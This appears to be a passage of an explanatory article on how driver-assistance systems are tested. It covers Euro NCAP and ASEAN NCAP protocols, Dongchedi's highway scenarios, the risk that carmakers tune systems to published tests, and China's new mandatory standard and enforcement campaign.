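Official bodies publish their test protocols, which lets carmakers prepare and lets other laboratories repeat the tests. In its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), Euro NCAP also encourages manufacturers to talk to the laboratory and check that they are satisfied with how it has set up their cars. This could prevent disputes like the one over blocked sensors in China. But publishing the protocols also lets a manufacturer tune its system to the published speeds and targets without making it better at handling other hazards.

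Dongchedi's results give some reason to worry about this. Electrek noticed that cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier emergency braking tests seemed to do worse with driver assistance on. The Leapmotor C10 had a five-star rating from the Australasian rating body ANCAP. But a star rating also covers how well a car protects people in a crash, and the Australian car may differ from the Chinese one, so a failed highway test doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

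Carmakers could have anticipated some of Dongchedi's scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Nissan Qashqai and VW ID.5 Excel in Highway Assist* (2022) describes tests in which one vehicle cuts in, as in Dongchedi's fifth scenario, and another cuts out to reveal what is ahead, as in its first. Dongchedi's versions added a guardrail or traffic beside the car, and preparing for the basic manoeuvre may not help enough when there is no room to swerve.

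Once an unannounced scenario has been used, manufacturers can train their systems for it. After the highway results came out, Musk said that Tesla was adding training data from its simulator and test tracks "to achieve 6/6", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*. If a Tesla later passed all six scenarios, the result might reflect better driving in general or practice on these hazards. A tester could distinguish the two by publishing the scoring rule but changing the obstacle, speed and gap for each round, and by giving every car the same changes and several runs.

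Repeating a test also requires a rule for combining the runs. The IVASA protocol for intelligent driving, from the South-East Asian rating body ASEAN NCAP, scores repeated encounters on public roads separately, removes the lowest 10% (always at least one result) and averages the rest. If a car handles nine roadworks perfectly and fails badly at the tenth, its score for roadworks is still perfect, apart from any separate penalties. Dropping the lowest scores makes the average less sensitive to one unlucky run, but it can also hide a rare, serious failure that a safety test should detect.

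### Rule changes in 2026

Euro NCAP introduced a new generation of protocols in January 2026. Its current assisted driving protocol and the separate *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) both date from July. The 2025 grades are therefore not directly comparable with results under the new protocols.

China has gone further and made a safety standard mandatory. People's Daily Online's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets requirements for systems that work in one lane, work across several lanes or follow a navigation route. About 70% of new passenger cars in China have combined driver assistance.

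The assessment will combine track tests, road trials and a review of the manufacturer's documents, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems in intelligent connected* (2026). This combination could catch problems that a single staged run would miss. The ministry had begun work on the standard in 2024, so Dongchedi's videos did not start the process, but they appeared two months before the September 2025 consultation draft. Neither news report mentions tests with altered signs or deliberate sensor interference.

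Regulators have also begun to check existing cars. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler calls it non-authoritative, four Chinese agencies started a one-year enforcement campaign in August 2026. It covers whether carmakers have tested their driver assistance adequately and whether they advertise its abilities accurately. The guide also lists a November draft on testing driving systems with end-to-end architectures, which is open for comment until 10 December 2026 and would be guidance, not a mandatory standard.
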